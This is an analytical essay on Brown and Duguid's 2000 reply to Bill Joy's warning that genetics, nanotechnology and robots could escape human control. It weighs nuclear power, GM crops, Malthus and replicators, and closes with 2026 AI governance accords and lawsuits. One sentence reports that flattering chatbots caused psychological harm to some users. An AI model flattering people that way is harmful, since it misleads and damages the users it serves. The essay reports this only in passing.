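# Brown and Duguid's reply to Bill Joy on runaway technology

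## Joy's warning and the essay that answered it

*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, is a short essay about whether society can control dangerous new technologies. It answers Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy had warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics might escape human control and end the human species. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous parts of all three. Brown and Duguid replied that Joy had examined the technologies closely but left out the society around them. They argued that governments, courts, protest movements and markets had slowed a feared technology before, and that similar forces were already acting on the new ones.

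The warning drew attention partly because of who gave it. Joy had cofounded Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and was its chief scientist. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create the Java programming language. Newspapers were covering the story by 14 March, the date of The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). The Industry Standard, a magazine, published Brown and Duguid's answer on 13 April.

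### Joy's argument

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and read part of a forthcoming book in which Kurzweil forecast that people would merge with robots. The book quoted a passage on human dependence on machines that troubled Joy, and it troubled him more when he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Nanotechnology worried him less at first because physicists had told him that it might never work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving at their historical pace for another 30 years, and that by 2030 engineers could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

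Joy's argument starts from self-replication, the ability of an organism or device to make copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator multiplies after its release, so the harm can grow far beyond the original act. Joy had spent much of 25 years working on computer networks, where self-replicating software can at worst disable machines or bring down a network. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR, would bring replication into the physical world. In genetics he feared an engineered plague, which he called a "White Plague" after a Frank Herbert novel about a vengeful molecular biologist. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", a scenario from the engineer Eric Drexler in which tiny replicators out-compete natural bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust. In robotics he feared a new species of intelligent robots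 that build improved copies of themselves.

Building a nuclear weapon took scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy thought GNR would require only knowledge, not big facilities or rare materials, putting what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of a small group or one person. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, which Wild Duck Review printed the same year, Joy said he feared a James Bond villain less than an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

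Joy also did not expect developers to stop voluntarily. Governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit and in competition with one another. He drew a parallel with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its physicists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. With GNR, commercial rewards would add to that momentum.

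Joy considered moving into space as a defence but rejected it, because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow the rest. He discussed shields at greater length. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanodevices that would find and destroy hostile replicators. Joy objected that it might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He told Walker that defence is at a disadvantage in any case, since it has to stop every virus, including unknown ones. The article is thinnest on defences. Joy discusses Drexler's shield and the Reagan-era plan for missile defence, then says that similar difficulties apply to genetics and robotics without examining any biological defence, such as vaccination or disease surveillance.

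Joy argued that if the technologies were so dangerous, accessible and lucrative, and no shield would work, the only option left was relinquishment. This meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was a second precedent. He wanted to enforce relinquishment through inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, in laboratories and in cyberspace. Companies would have to open up proprietary work, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly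 for it.

Joy acknowledged that this would be hard. GNR research is hard to separate into military and commercial work, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also described the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to put atomic weapons work under international control, which the United Nations never adopted.

The article gives a few dates and numbers that later readers can check it against. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply, would quite likely come within 20 years, so by about 2020. For the chance of human extinction, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy's own reasoning about GNR does not yield a probability.

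### Brown and Duguid's reply

Brown was chief scientist of the Xerox Corporation and director of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a well-known computing laboratory. Duguid was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied the social and cultural side of education and consulted for PARC. They knew some of Joy's subject firsthand because Drexler and another leading advocate of nanotechnology, Ralph Merkle, had worked with them at PARC on software for designing molecular devices.

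Brown and Duguid also had an argument ready. Their book *The Social Life of Information* had come out in March 2000, just before Joy's article. In it they argued that designers and forecasters who attend only to information, and ignore the people and organisations that use it, build frustrating products and make bad predictions. One of their targets was "endism", the habit of announcing that a new technology will end the book, the office, the city or the nation-state. Joy's article, which warned that technology could end humanity, looked to them like the extreme case. This background helps to explain why they replied so quickly, and why they fitted Joy into a pattern they had found in business forecasting, even though the business forecasters were not predicting extinction.

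The essay runs to about seven printed pages and moves quickly between examples. Laid out in order, the case has five premises.

1. *Forecasts from a technology alone mislead.* Brown and Duguid call this way of forecasting tunnel vision. In the 1950s, they recall, futurists expected a small nuclear plant in every home. The futurists had left out the protesters, regulators and treaties that went on to slow nuclear power to a crawl.
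2. *Social systems slow and redirect technologies.* By social systems the essay means governments, courts, organisations, social movements, professional networks, local communities and markets. Genetically modified food is the main current example: in about a year its makers had gone from apparent triumph to fighting consumer boycotts.
3. *Joy's steps to catastrophe are very large.* Futurologists, in the essay's phrase, count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Joy goes from genetic engineering to a white plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from peptides (short chains of amino acids) that copy themselves to a species of robots.
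4. *Robots lack a social life.* People learn to speak, think and use common sense by living among other people. Robots don't, and so Brown and Duguid expect them to remain useful helpers and no rival to humanity.
5. *Warnings provoke action.* Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid say that both men helped to prevent what they predicted, and call such warnings self-unfulfilling prophecies.

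Brown and Duguid conclude that nothing in Joy's account shows that the technologies are uncontrollable. This is a modest claim, since a technology can be controllable in principle and still go uncontrolled, and they never promise a good outcome.

If robots are socially inept and the steps to disaster are huge, then the danger is far away and people have time. Those premises may no longer hold as the technologies improve. The claims about social systems and about warnings are meant to hold even when the danger is close, and once the technology has arrived, the argument depends entirely on them.

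Brown and Duguid are polite to Joy. They describe him as an awe-inspiring technologist, say that each of his three technologies deserves serious thought, and close by thanking him for admitting there could be trouble ahead when so many of his peers saw none.

The reply of April 2000 mentions self-replication only in passing, which is a large omission because Joy's whole case rests on it. Brown and Duguid discuss it at length in the longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a chapter in Peter Denning's collection *The Invisible Future*. They argue there that every replicator depends on an environment that people can change. They also give the underlying error its academic name, technological determinism, which is the belief that a technology's own logic settles what happens to society. They propose instead "co-evolution", in which technology and society continually shape each other.

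Brown and Duguid are also more worried in the chapter than in the essay. They write that the threats are real, that the ties between people, technology and environment don't guarantee anyone a secure future, and that society needs "radically new institutions". This brings them closer to Joy than either side seems to have noticed. They object in the chapter that Joy relies on principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, but he also asked for treaties and international inspection, which are on their own list of social systems. Joy told Walker that society lacked the institutional mechanisms for such choices and would "have to develop some new mechanisms". The two sides differ on whether those institutions should forbid whole lines of research, and whether society can build them in time, since Joy thought that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture.

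### Reception and the other replies

The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted the essay in its science and technology policy yearbook for 2001. *Xerox PARC's JSB on nanotechnology*, a short notice from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, calls the essay worthwhile. But Brown and Duguid had written that nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulations to working nanodevices, and the notice asks why they assumed that no such plan existed.

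Other technologists answered Joy in the same months. Nearly all of them rejected relinquishment, but for conflicting reasons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's premises. He said he often ended up defending Joy against people who doubted that the technologies were feasible, though he thought self-replicating nanodevices were probably more than two decades away. He objected to Joy's remedy because he thought nanotechnology grew out of a general trend toward smaller devices, not a single programme that anyone could shut down, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. He favoured a "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only specific designs, such as devices able to replicate in a natural environment.

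Kurzweil disagrees with Brown and Duguid about forecasting. Brown and Duguid say that futurists skip over the hard intermediate steps. Kurzweil says that sceptics expect too little because they assume progress will continue at its present rate, when it is actually exponential. He concedes that people overestimate what will happen in the short term because they leave out necessary details. Both errors are possible. Which one matters more depends on the technology and on how far ahead one is looking, and neither side offered a way to tell in advance.

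Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted both the forecasts and the remedy. In a column excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if nobody can settle that with decades of hindsight, nobody can decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He added that faster chips won't necessarily be smarter. In an exchange of letters, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he went further, writing that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. This misses Joy's point, because if one person can release something that copies itself, a single bad actor may be enough to do widespread harm even if the ratio never changes.

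Sid Karin, who directed a U.S. national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis in July 2000 but welcomed the debate. He asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in children. Of these critics, only Brown and Duguid based their main argument on how institutions work. Kurzweil and Dertouzos both endorsed regulation and professional guidelines but more or less assumed these could work.

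Joy seems never to have answered Brown and Duguid by name. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) asked him whether the criticism had affected him. "Not really," Joy said. "Very few of them were well-considered." He stood by everything he had written. He thought the most interesting critics were those who had asked what needed to be done. He admitted that a set of solutions would have made the article less striking, and he had put some suggestions in the Washington Post soon after it appeared. Brown and Duguid had complained in 2000 that Joy knew how to sound the alarm but gave little thought to the response. By 2003 Joy had written two book manuscripts on the subject. He was holding back the second, which was meant to say what to do, because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions.

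## How society slows and redirects a technology

Brown and Duguid's first two premises are that forecasts based on a technology alone are misleading, and that social systems slow and redirect technologies. Both could be true and Joy's fear could still be justified, because a society that usually slows technologies might fail once. So it matters what slowed the technologies in their examples, and whether it would also slow an engineered plague or a runaway machine.

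### Tunnel vision and co-evolution

Forecasters with tunnel vision overlook the customers, rivals, regulators and neighbours who will influence whether anyone uses a technology. Brown and Duguid trace this habit to technological determinism, which optimists can hold as easily as pessimists, so they treat Joy's gloom and *Wired*'s earlier cheerfulness as the same mistake. They argue instead that technology and society co-evolve, so neither follows a path that a forecaster could trace without considering the other.

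Brown and Duguid test determinism against the example of office work. Futurists had expected the internet to send people home to work for themselves in "electronic cottages". But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the number of self-employed people outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year fall since 1960. This is fair evidence against the forecasts, although five boom years are a short test. Working from home did become common two decades later, when a pandemic closed offices. The technology had been ready for years, but it took a social shock to change people's habits. That fits co-evolution better than determinism, but it also suggests that forecasters with tunnel vision may be wrong about when a change will happen more often than about whether it will.

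Brown and Duguid use the term "6-D lenses" for the same error applied to a set of fashionable ideas, among them decentralization, demassification and disintermediation (cutting out the middleman). A futurist who takes one of these ideas to its extreme concludes that firms will dissolve into markets, or that distance will stop mattering. Meanwhile, companies were merging into larger ones, and the people who built the tools for working at a distance kept crowding into Silicon Valley.

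A weakness of co-evolution is that it covers so many social systems, from courts to markets to professional networks, that almost any outcome counts as society shaping technology. A product that spreads quickly because people want to buy it fits the theory as well as one that protesters stop. The idea is useful as a warning against leaving out social factors, but it can't be used to predict whether society will slow a particular technology or speed it up.

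### Nuclear power

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that uranium-235 would soon heat and light their homes. He predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the car, though families would make most journeys by rocket, and that class, cities and nations would disappear. Langer granted that nobody had worked any of this out, but he thought only "difficulties of detail" remained.

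Brown and Duguid use Langer as an example of tunnel vision, and he is a good one. He is weaker evidence that society slows technology, because household reactors never got far enough for anyone to protest against them. In a footnote, they quote Langer's colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer, who wrote in 1945 that he did not expect cars and aeroplanes to run on nuclear units. Engineering problems were enough to rule out such uses. For example, a reactor needs heavy shielding, so it could not fit in a typewriter.

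Industrial nuclear plants are a better test. Brown and Duguid report that as late as 1974, experts expected the oil crisis to spur construction and the United States to have some 4,000 plants by the end of the century. About 100 were running when the century ended, and nobody was building more. Brown and Duguid give no source for the 4,000, which looks too high. The US Atomic Energy Commission then expected about 1,000, so the larger number may have been a forecast for the whole world. Even the forecast of 1,000 was about ten times too high.

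Brown and Duguid attribute the slowing of nuclear power to protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the dates don't fit this explanation very well. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about three decades. Orders had already collapsed, mainly for economic reasons, before the accidents at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island in March 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986. The oil crisis, which was supposed to help nuclear power, had cut the growth in demand for electricity, while interest rates and construction costs climbed.

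Protest and regulation still mattered, largely because they raised costs. New safety rules forced builders to redesign plants halfway through construction, and opponents could prolong licensing hearings while interest accumulated on the loans. The clearest case of a community stopping a reactor is Shoreham, on Long Island. The utility spent more than $5 billion to finish the plant, but the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and Shoreham never operated commercially.

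Brown and Duguid give a fuller account in the chapter than in the essay, adding fiscal limits, unforeseen technical problems and the interests of coal and gas producers. They also note, drawing on the economist Michael Damian, that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because other countries had. This imitation was also a social force, but it encouraged adoption. In France, where the state owned the utility, engineers built more than 50 reactors in the decades when American orders dried up.

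By 2025 the United States had 94 working reactors, which supplied a little under a fifth of its electricity. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. By then the politics had shifted in favour of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new licences within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Technology companies also wanted the electricity for data centres. Governments can evidently loosen restrictions on a technology as well as impose them, but cost has been a harder obstacle to remove.

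### Genetically modified crops

Modified crops fit the premise better, at least for the years Brown and Duguid covered. Between 1999 and 2001 European governments put up legal and regulatory barriers, protesters in India attacked companies that sold engineered seed, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. The StarLink affair shows how such pressures combined. American regulators had approved this engineered corn only for animal feed because they could not rule out that it caused allergies. In 2000 campaigners paid for laboratory tests that found it in taco shells. Grain companies began turning away carloads that might contain it. Brown and Duguid put the maker's income from licensing StarLink at less than $1 million and its clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions.

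Regulators had imposed a restriction, activists had run a test and buyers had refused to buy, which together made one careless product ruinous. Will Carpenter, who had led Monsanto's biotechnology strategy, blamed the industry's troubles on "arrogance and incompetence". Another supporter of the technology, Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, told the *New York Times* in January 2001 that food biotechnology was dead.

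Miller was wrong. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2024. Over 90 percent of American corn, soybeans and cotton is now genetically engineered. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, but European livestock eat imported modified soy. Sterile seeds never reached the market, and Monsanto dropped an engineered wheat in 2004 after foreign buyers made clear they didn't want it.

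Cost did little to slow genetically modified crops, since the seed was profitable for many farmers. Regulation kept the crops out of European fields, and buyers decided which crops were worth selling elsewhere. Protest worked where it influenced regulators or buyers. Together these pressures redirected the technology but slowed it only in some places. Brown and Duguid had taken two years of bad news as a sign that genetic engineering was "no longer unbridled", but two years is a short trend to extrapolate from.

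### Reactors and bombs

Brown and Duguid's main nuclear precedent is the power station, but Joy's was the bomb, which society did much worse at controlling. Joy (2000) recounts that after the Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The main institutions that might have prevented this arms race came later, with the International Atomic Energy Agency founded in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect in 1970.

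A defender of Brown and Duguid can answer that those institutions did a good deal once they existed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. How much of this is due to treaties, and how much to deterrence or luck, is hard to say. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reads the record of arms control as "slight" progress. The United States and Russia never accepted inspections of nuclear sites at any time and place, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of investigating or enforcing anything. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from that convention in 2001. In fact it rejected a draft inspection agreement and remained a member.)

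Hughes's evidence also weakens Joy's argument, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing the biological weapons treaty, which Joy used as his model of relinquishment. Hughes concludes that countries will never agree to ban technologies with large peaceful uses, and that only international regulators with real enforcement powers could contain them. He admits that governments have shown little willingness to create such regulators.

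A company that wants to build a reactor needs a site, a licence, loans and decades of customers, and can be refused any of them. A small group growing a pathogen, as Joy feared, needs none of these. Joy pressed this point in Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview that appeared three days before Brown and Duguid's essay. He said that commercial companies did not worry him. Many firms with dangerous technology in their laboratories would be difficult to manage but "not inconceivable", he said, whereas giving every person in the world that power was unacceptable. This is in tension with what he told Walker the same year, that he feared an ordinary business venture more than a lone villain. The social constraints Brown and Duguid describe work fairly well on businesses, but most of them do not work on individuals who want no customers.

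Brown and Duguid's best answer to Joy is that hardly anybody does science alone. They describe laboratories as a network in which people constantly watch each other's work, which makes a release easier to trace and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. An attacker outside that network still has to buy equipment and materials from firms that governments can regulate. But that is true only while the work requires such supplies, and Joy expected that requirement to end. He told Salon that within 20 or 30 years people would be able to design new diseases and build them with their own computers.

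### Whether institutions can keep up

Joy gave Salon seven reasons why the new technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. He put speed first. The others were self-replication, irreversible releases, commercial ownership, cheap access to the tools, the blurred line between machines and life, and unpredictable results. He mentioned a thousandfold gap between technology and culture to Walker, but he did not say how he arrived at that figure, and the two have no common unit of measurement, so it is best read as emphasis.

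In *Gare aux robots cingles*, published in the French newspaper *Libération* in August 2000, Joy (2000) used the example of Napster, a program that let people copy music from one another over the internet. He thought it an open question whether governments and courts could still protect intellectual property. The courts acted quickly, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001. But people kept copying music through other programs, some of which had no central company to sue, and record companies lost revenue for more than a decade before licensed streaming brought it back. The law could stop a company within two years, but it took far longer to change what millions of individuals were doing.

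Brown and Duguid reject talk of a race between technology and culture as determinist. In a footnote to the chapter, they criticise the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart for writing that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind. They argue that this assumes technology has a logic of its own.

In an interview with Gill (2001) in *Technology, Society, and the Future*, Brown said that the accelerating speed of some advances "demands that we strive harder" to build institutions that "keep the co-evolution intact". He wanted new institutions that could move as fast as the technology, but admitted that people had only "a smattering of understanding" of what they would look like. Brown and Duguid's essay presents co-evolution as the way technology and society always develop, but in the interview Brown treats it as something that can fail and that people have to work to keep going. This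 is a large concession to Joy, and it makes Brown's position more believable.

The chapter partly answers the objection that institutions are too slow to keep up with technology. Brown and Duguid point out that institutions often slow change, which is useful when speed is part of the problem. An institution does not need to match a technology's pace if the technology has to pass through it. Brown and Duguid's other historical example is less reassuring. They cite the political scientist Robert Putnam on the wave of American associations and laws, from the Red Cross to antitrust legislation, that people created in response to the upheavals of industrialisation. This took several decades, and many people lived with bad housing and disease in the meantime.

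### What Joy had proposed

Others shared Brown and Duguid's view that Joy had neglected society's response. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, found that Joy offered few practical proposals beyond relinquishment, and The Harvard Crimson reported that he stopped short of proposing a governing body in a May 2000 talk. But the inspections Joy called for in *Wired* would have needed institutions to run them, and he told Reiss he wished his suggestions in the *Washington Post* had received more attention.

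In *Libération*, Joy proposed measures beyond the inspections and the scientists' oath. He wanted a public debate to assess the new technologies and their risks. Companies working with dangerous techniques would have to buy large insurance policies, which would give them a reason to choose safer methods. Researchers could handle the genomes of smallpox and other deadly diseases only in secure laboratories under international control, even for commercial work. He would ban unrestricted nanotechnology.

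The proposal for compulsory insurance goes further than anything Brown and Duguid say about how markets might slow a technology. Joy told Reiss in 2003 that markets don't account for whatever is missing from the cost equations, "especially catastrophic events". Compulsory insurance would include some of the cost of those events, but no insurer could pay out after an extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone would set the premium.

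Joy was not much of a determinist either. He told Salon that people had designed their constitution and economic system, and had chosen to have a social safety net even though business would be more efficient without one. He was hopeful because he thought they could choose again. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences treated his challenge as one about institutions. Its *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* reports that a working group examined the claim by Joy and others that existing legal, economic and social mechanisms were dangerously inadequate.

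Brown and Duguid are about half right that Joy neglected society's response to technology. He named institutions but said little about how anyone would get governments and companies to accept them.

### Institutions and AI in 2026

The same argument is now going on about artificial intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. A companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, rejects technological determinism as Brown and Duguid did, and treats this as a core premise, arguing that social effects can't be predicted from "the logic of the technology alone".

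Narayanan and Kapoor add a mechanism that Brown and Duguid's essay lacks. They separate the invention of a method from its use in products, the spread of those products, and the changes that organisations and laws must make around them. Each stage has its own pace, and the later ones move at human speed. In slides for a talk, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which paid off only after owners had reorganised the work. He cites early survey figures showing that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a related complaint, that writers on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) treat it as a solvent for human institutions. That view is close to what Brown and Duguid called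 endism.

Slow adoption protects jobs and industries better than it protects against a catastrophe. As with reactors, a technology has to reach millions of users to change an economy, but one user can be enough to do great harm. The companies that build AI can also adopt it themselves without waiting for anyone else's managers or lawyers. The guide's point about unpredictable effects can support either side. Its examples are AI companions and the psychological harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, which surprised most observers. Joy also listed unpredictability, as a reason to expect that regulators would be unprepared.

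Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Brown and Duguid over what to do. According to a review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, they think that safety laws aimed at catastrophic harm from general AI would be premature and would probably solve the wrong problems. Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into new institutions as into the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's position risks being circular, because if lawmakers hold off on the assumption that institutions will slow AI down anyway, they leave out the law, which is one of the institutions that might have slowed it.

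The American government has so far preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

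The accord at first had no dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The first deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to say whether the accord has changed how the companies build or release models. An auditor whom a company hires under a voluntary agreement has no power comparable to that of nuclear regulators, who could refuse a plant its licence. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

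According to *Claims Journal*, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs want something close to Joy's relinquishment, and they are seeking it through the courts, where Brown and Duguid told him to look for restraints on technology. The companies do not have to stop unless a judge orders them to, and an order would apply only to the companies sued.

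## Self-replication and warnings that prevent what they predict

Most of the social systems Brown and Duguid list act on a technology while somebody is building, selling or using it. Joy feared self-replicating technologies that would keep spreading after that, with no company left to sue and no customer able to refuse them. Brown and Duguid reply that such replicators are a long way off and that people could control the environment any replicator needs. They also expect warnings like Joy's to make people act in time.

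### Counting to a million

Brown and Duguid's complaint that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" is about engineering. Somebody takes a first step towards a technology, and forecasters treat the remaining steps as routine. In the chapter, they quote a 1945 book whose author foresaw no very difficult problems in making atomic cars and expected them to replace 30 million ordinary ones within a few years, although nobody had yet developed a nuclear car engine. They add that people rarely predict explosive growth where it does happen, as with the World Wide Web, and often predict it where it doesn't.

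Brown and Duguid fairly accuse Joy of leaping to a white plague and to runaway nanotechnology, because he describes few of the steps in between. But the leap from peptides to a robot species is partly their own invention. Joy mentioned a peptide that helps to make copies of itself because it suggested that self-replication might be more fundamental than people had thought, and so harder to control. He bases his claim about robots on computing power, in another part of the article. Still, the peptide was weak evidence. Brown and Duguid point out that Stuart Kauffman, who had written about it in *Nature*, was unsure whether it was "a mere curiosity or seminal".

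Joy had also anticipated the objection. He wrote that the last step in proving a technology isn't always large and hard, and that self-replication could arrive as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had.

The joke about counting obscures a difference between replicators and atomic cars. A factory has to build every car, but a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a million descendants after 20 doublings, which take less than seven hours. Making the first replicator may take decades, but after that the population does quickly reach a million unless something in the surroundings stops it.

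### Malthus's arithmetic

Brown and Duguid's historical example of a feared replicator is humanity. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years. After 200 years, or eight doublings, it would be 2^8 = 256 times its original size. He thought food production could grow by at most the size of the original harvest every 25 years, so after 200 years it would be 1 + 8 = 9 times as large. Each person would then have 9/256 of the original share, or about one twenty-eighth.

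By 2000 the world's population had in fact grown about sixfold, or one doubling roughly every 77 years. Food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid credit more productive farming, more farmland and the move to industrial cities, where families needed fewer children and social norms stopped favouring large families.

Brown and Duguid are a little unfair to Malthus. His figure of 256 was what would happen if nothing held the population back, not a forecast, and he was sure that something would hold it back. A footnote in their chapter quotes him saying that "the strong law of necessity" keeps human numbers down to what the food supply allows. He was wrong about how much food there would be and about why people would have fewer children.

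For Joy's argument to work, a replicator only has to do enough damage before it stops growing. Brown and Duguid write that the first lesson for any new virus is "Don't be too efficient", since a virus that kills its hosts too quickly has nowhere left to reproduce. But this limit protects a species only if the disease depends on that species alone. The chytrid fungus has wiped out dozens of amphibian species, partly because it can survive on others that tolerate it.

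### Changing a replicator's surroundings

Brown and Duguid argue that people can change a replicator's surroundings even when they can't attack the replicator directly. People have long fought infectious disease by washing their hands, discouraging spitting in public, regulating burial places and requiring doctors to report cases. With a computer virus, users can disconnect from the network or shut the machine down. The network that spreads the virus also spreads the cure and helps investigators trace the virus to its source.

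Brown and Duguid's example of a replicator out of control is *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a seaweed that escaped from aquariums and was spreading off France and California when they wrote. People could control its environment only while the patches were small. In California, divers found the weed in 2000, covered it with tarpaulins and poisoned it with chlorine, and officials had declared it eradicated by 2006. In the Mediterranean, a biologist noticed a patch of about one square metre in 1984, but the authorities argued for years over whether it mattered. By the time they agreed that it did, the weed had spread too far to remove.

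Human disease has followed a similar pattern. Health workers stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak by isolating patients, after about 8,000 cases. Covid-19 spread through people who had no symptoms yet, and the same methods only slowed it. But people could organise against both diseases, as Brown and Duguid expected.

Brown and Duguid admit that changing an environment can do harm of its own. The insecticide DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria but did long-term damage to other species. A harder problem for them is that the computer comparison doesn't carry over to the natural world, because nobody can shut off an ocean the way a user can unplug a computer.

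### Nanotechnology after 2000

Brown and Duguid add that the first artificial replicators would be weak. They rely on Ralph Merkle, their former colleague at PARC, who wrote that artificial self-replicating systems work only in "carefully controlled artificial environments". Merkle argued that designing a machine that copies itself is hard even under those conditions, and that giving it the adaptability of living things is much harder. He advocated nanotechnology and so had some interest in reassuring people, but his argument has held up well.

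Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers by about 2020, but it didn't happen. Nanotechnology grew into a large field, mostly of new materials, coatings, chip manufacturing and drug delivery, none of which requires self-replicating machines. Researchers have made simpler things replicate. In 2021 an American team reported that clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells into new clumps, which then did the same. The clumps fit Merkle's description, since they replicated for only a few generations, in a dish where the researchers supplied the loose cells.

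Drexler changed his mind about the danger as well. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, since a fixed factory would be more efficient and easier to control. They thought gray goo could not arise by accident, though someone might still build it deliberately.

Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology, and Joy's timing was wrong. This supports the charge about counting, but it is little evidence of whether society could restrain a replicator, because nobody has yet had to control the environment of a runaway nanodevice. Chemistry and engineering held assemblers back, as did the lack of a commercial reason to build anything that could live in the wild.

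### Engineered organisms

The argument from fragility is much weaker in biology. Merkle contrasted machines with living systems, which have hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind them, and a genetic engineer starts with a living system. Changes made in a laboratory often leave an organism less fit than its wild relatives, which supports Brown and Duguid's argument. But some engineered organisms survive in the wild. Modified canola grows along roadsides in North Dakota where nobody planted it. It does little harm there, but it shows that an engineered organism can live without a specialised environment.

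Brown and Duguid seem to have noticed the difference. When they write that replicators will "emerge weak and vulnerable", they mean nanotechnology and robots. For organisms, they rely on hygiene, regulation and the watchfulness of other laboratories, and they say that releasing a particularly damaging one would be grave. They also limit the claim in time, writing that the steps to annihilation are harder than the steps to contain a threat "at present and probably for a good while into the future".

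### Prophecies that defeat themselves

If the danger from organisms is real but some way off, the outcome depends heavily on whether a warning leads people to act in time, as warnings sometimes do. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most sprays containing these gases in 1978, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

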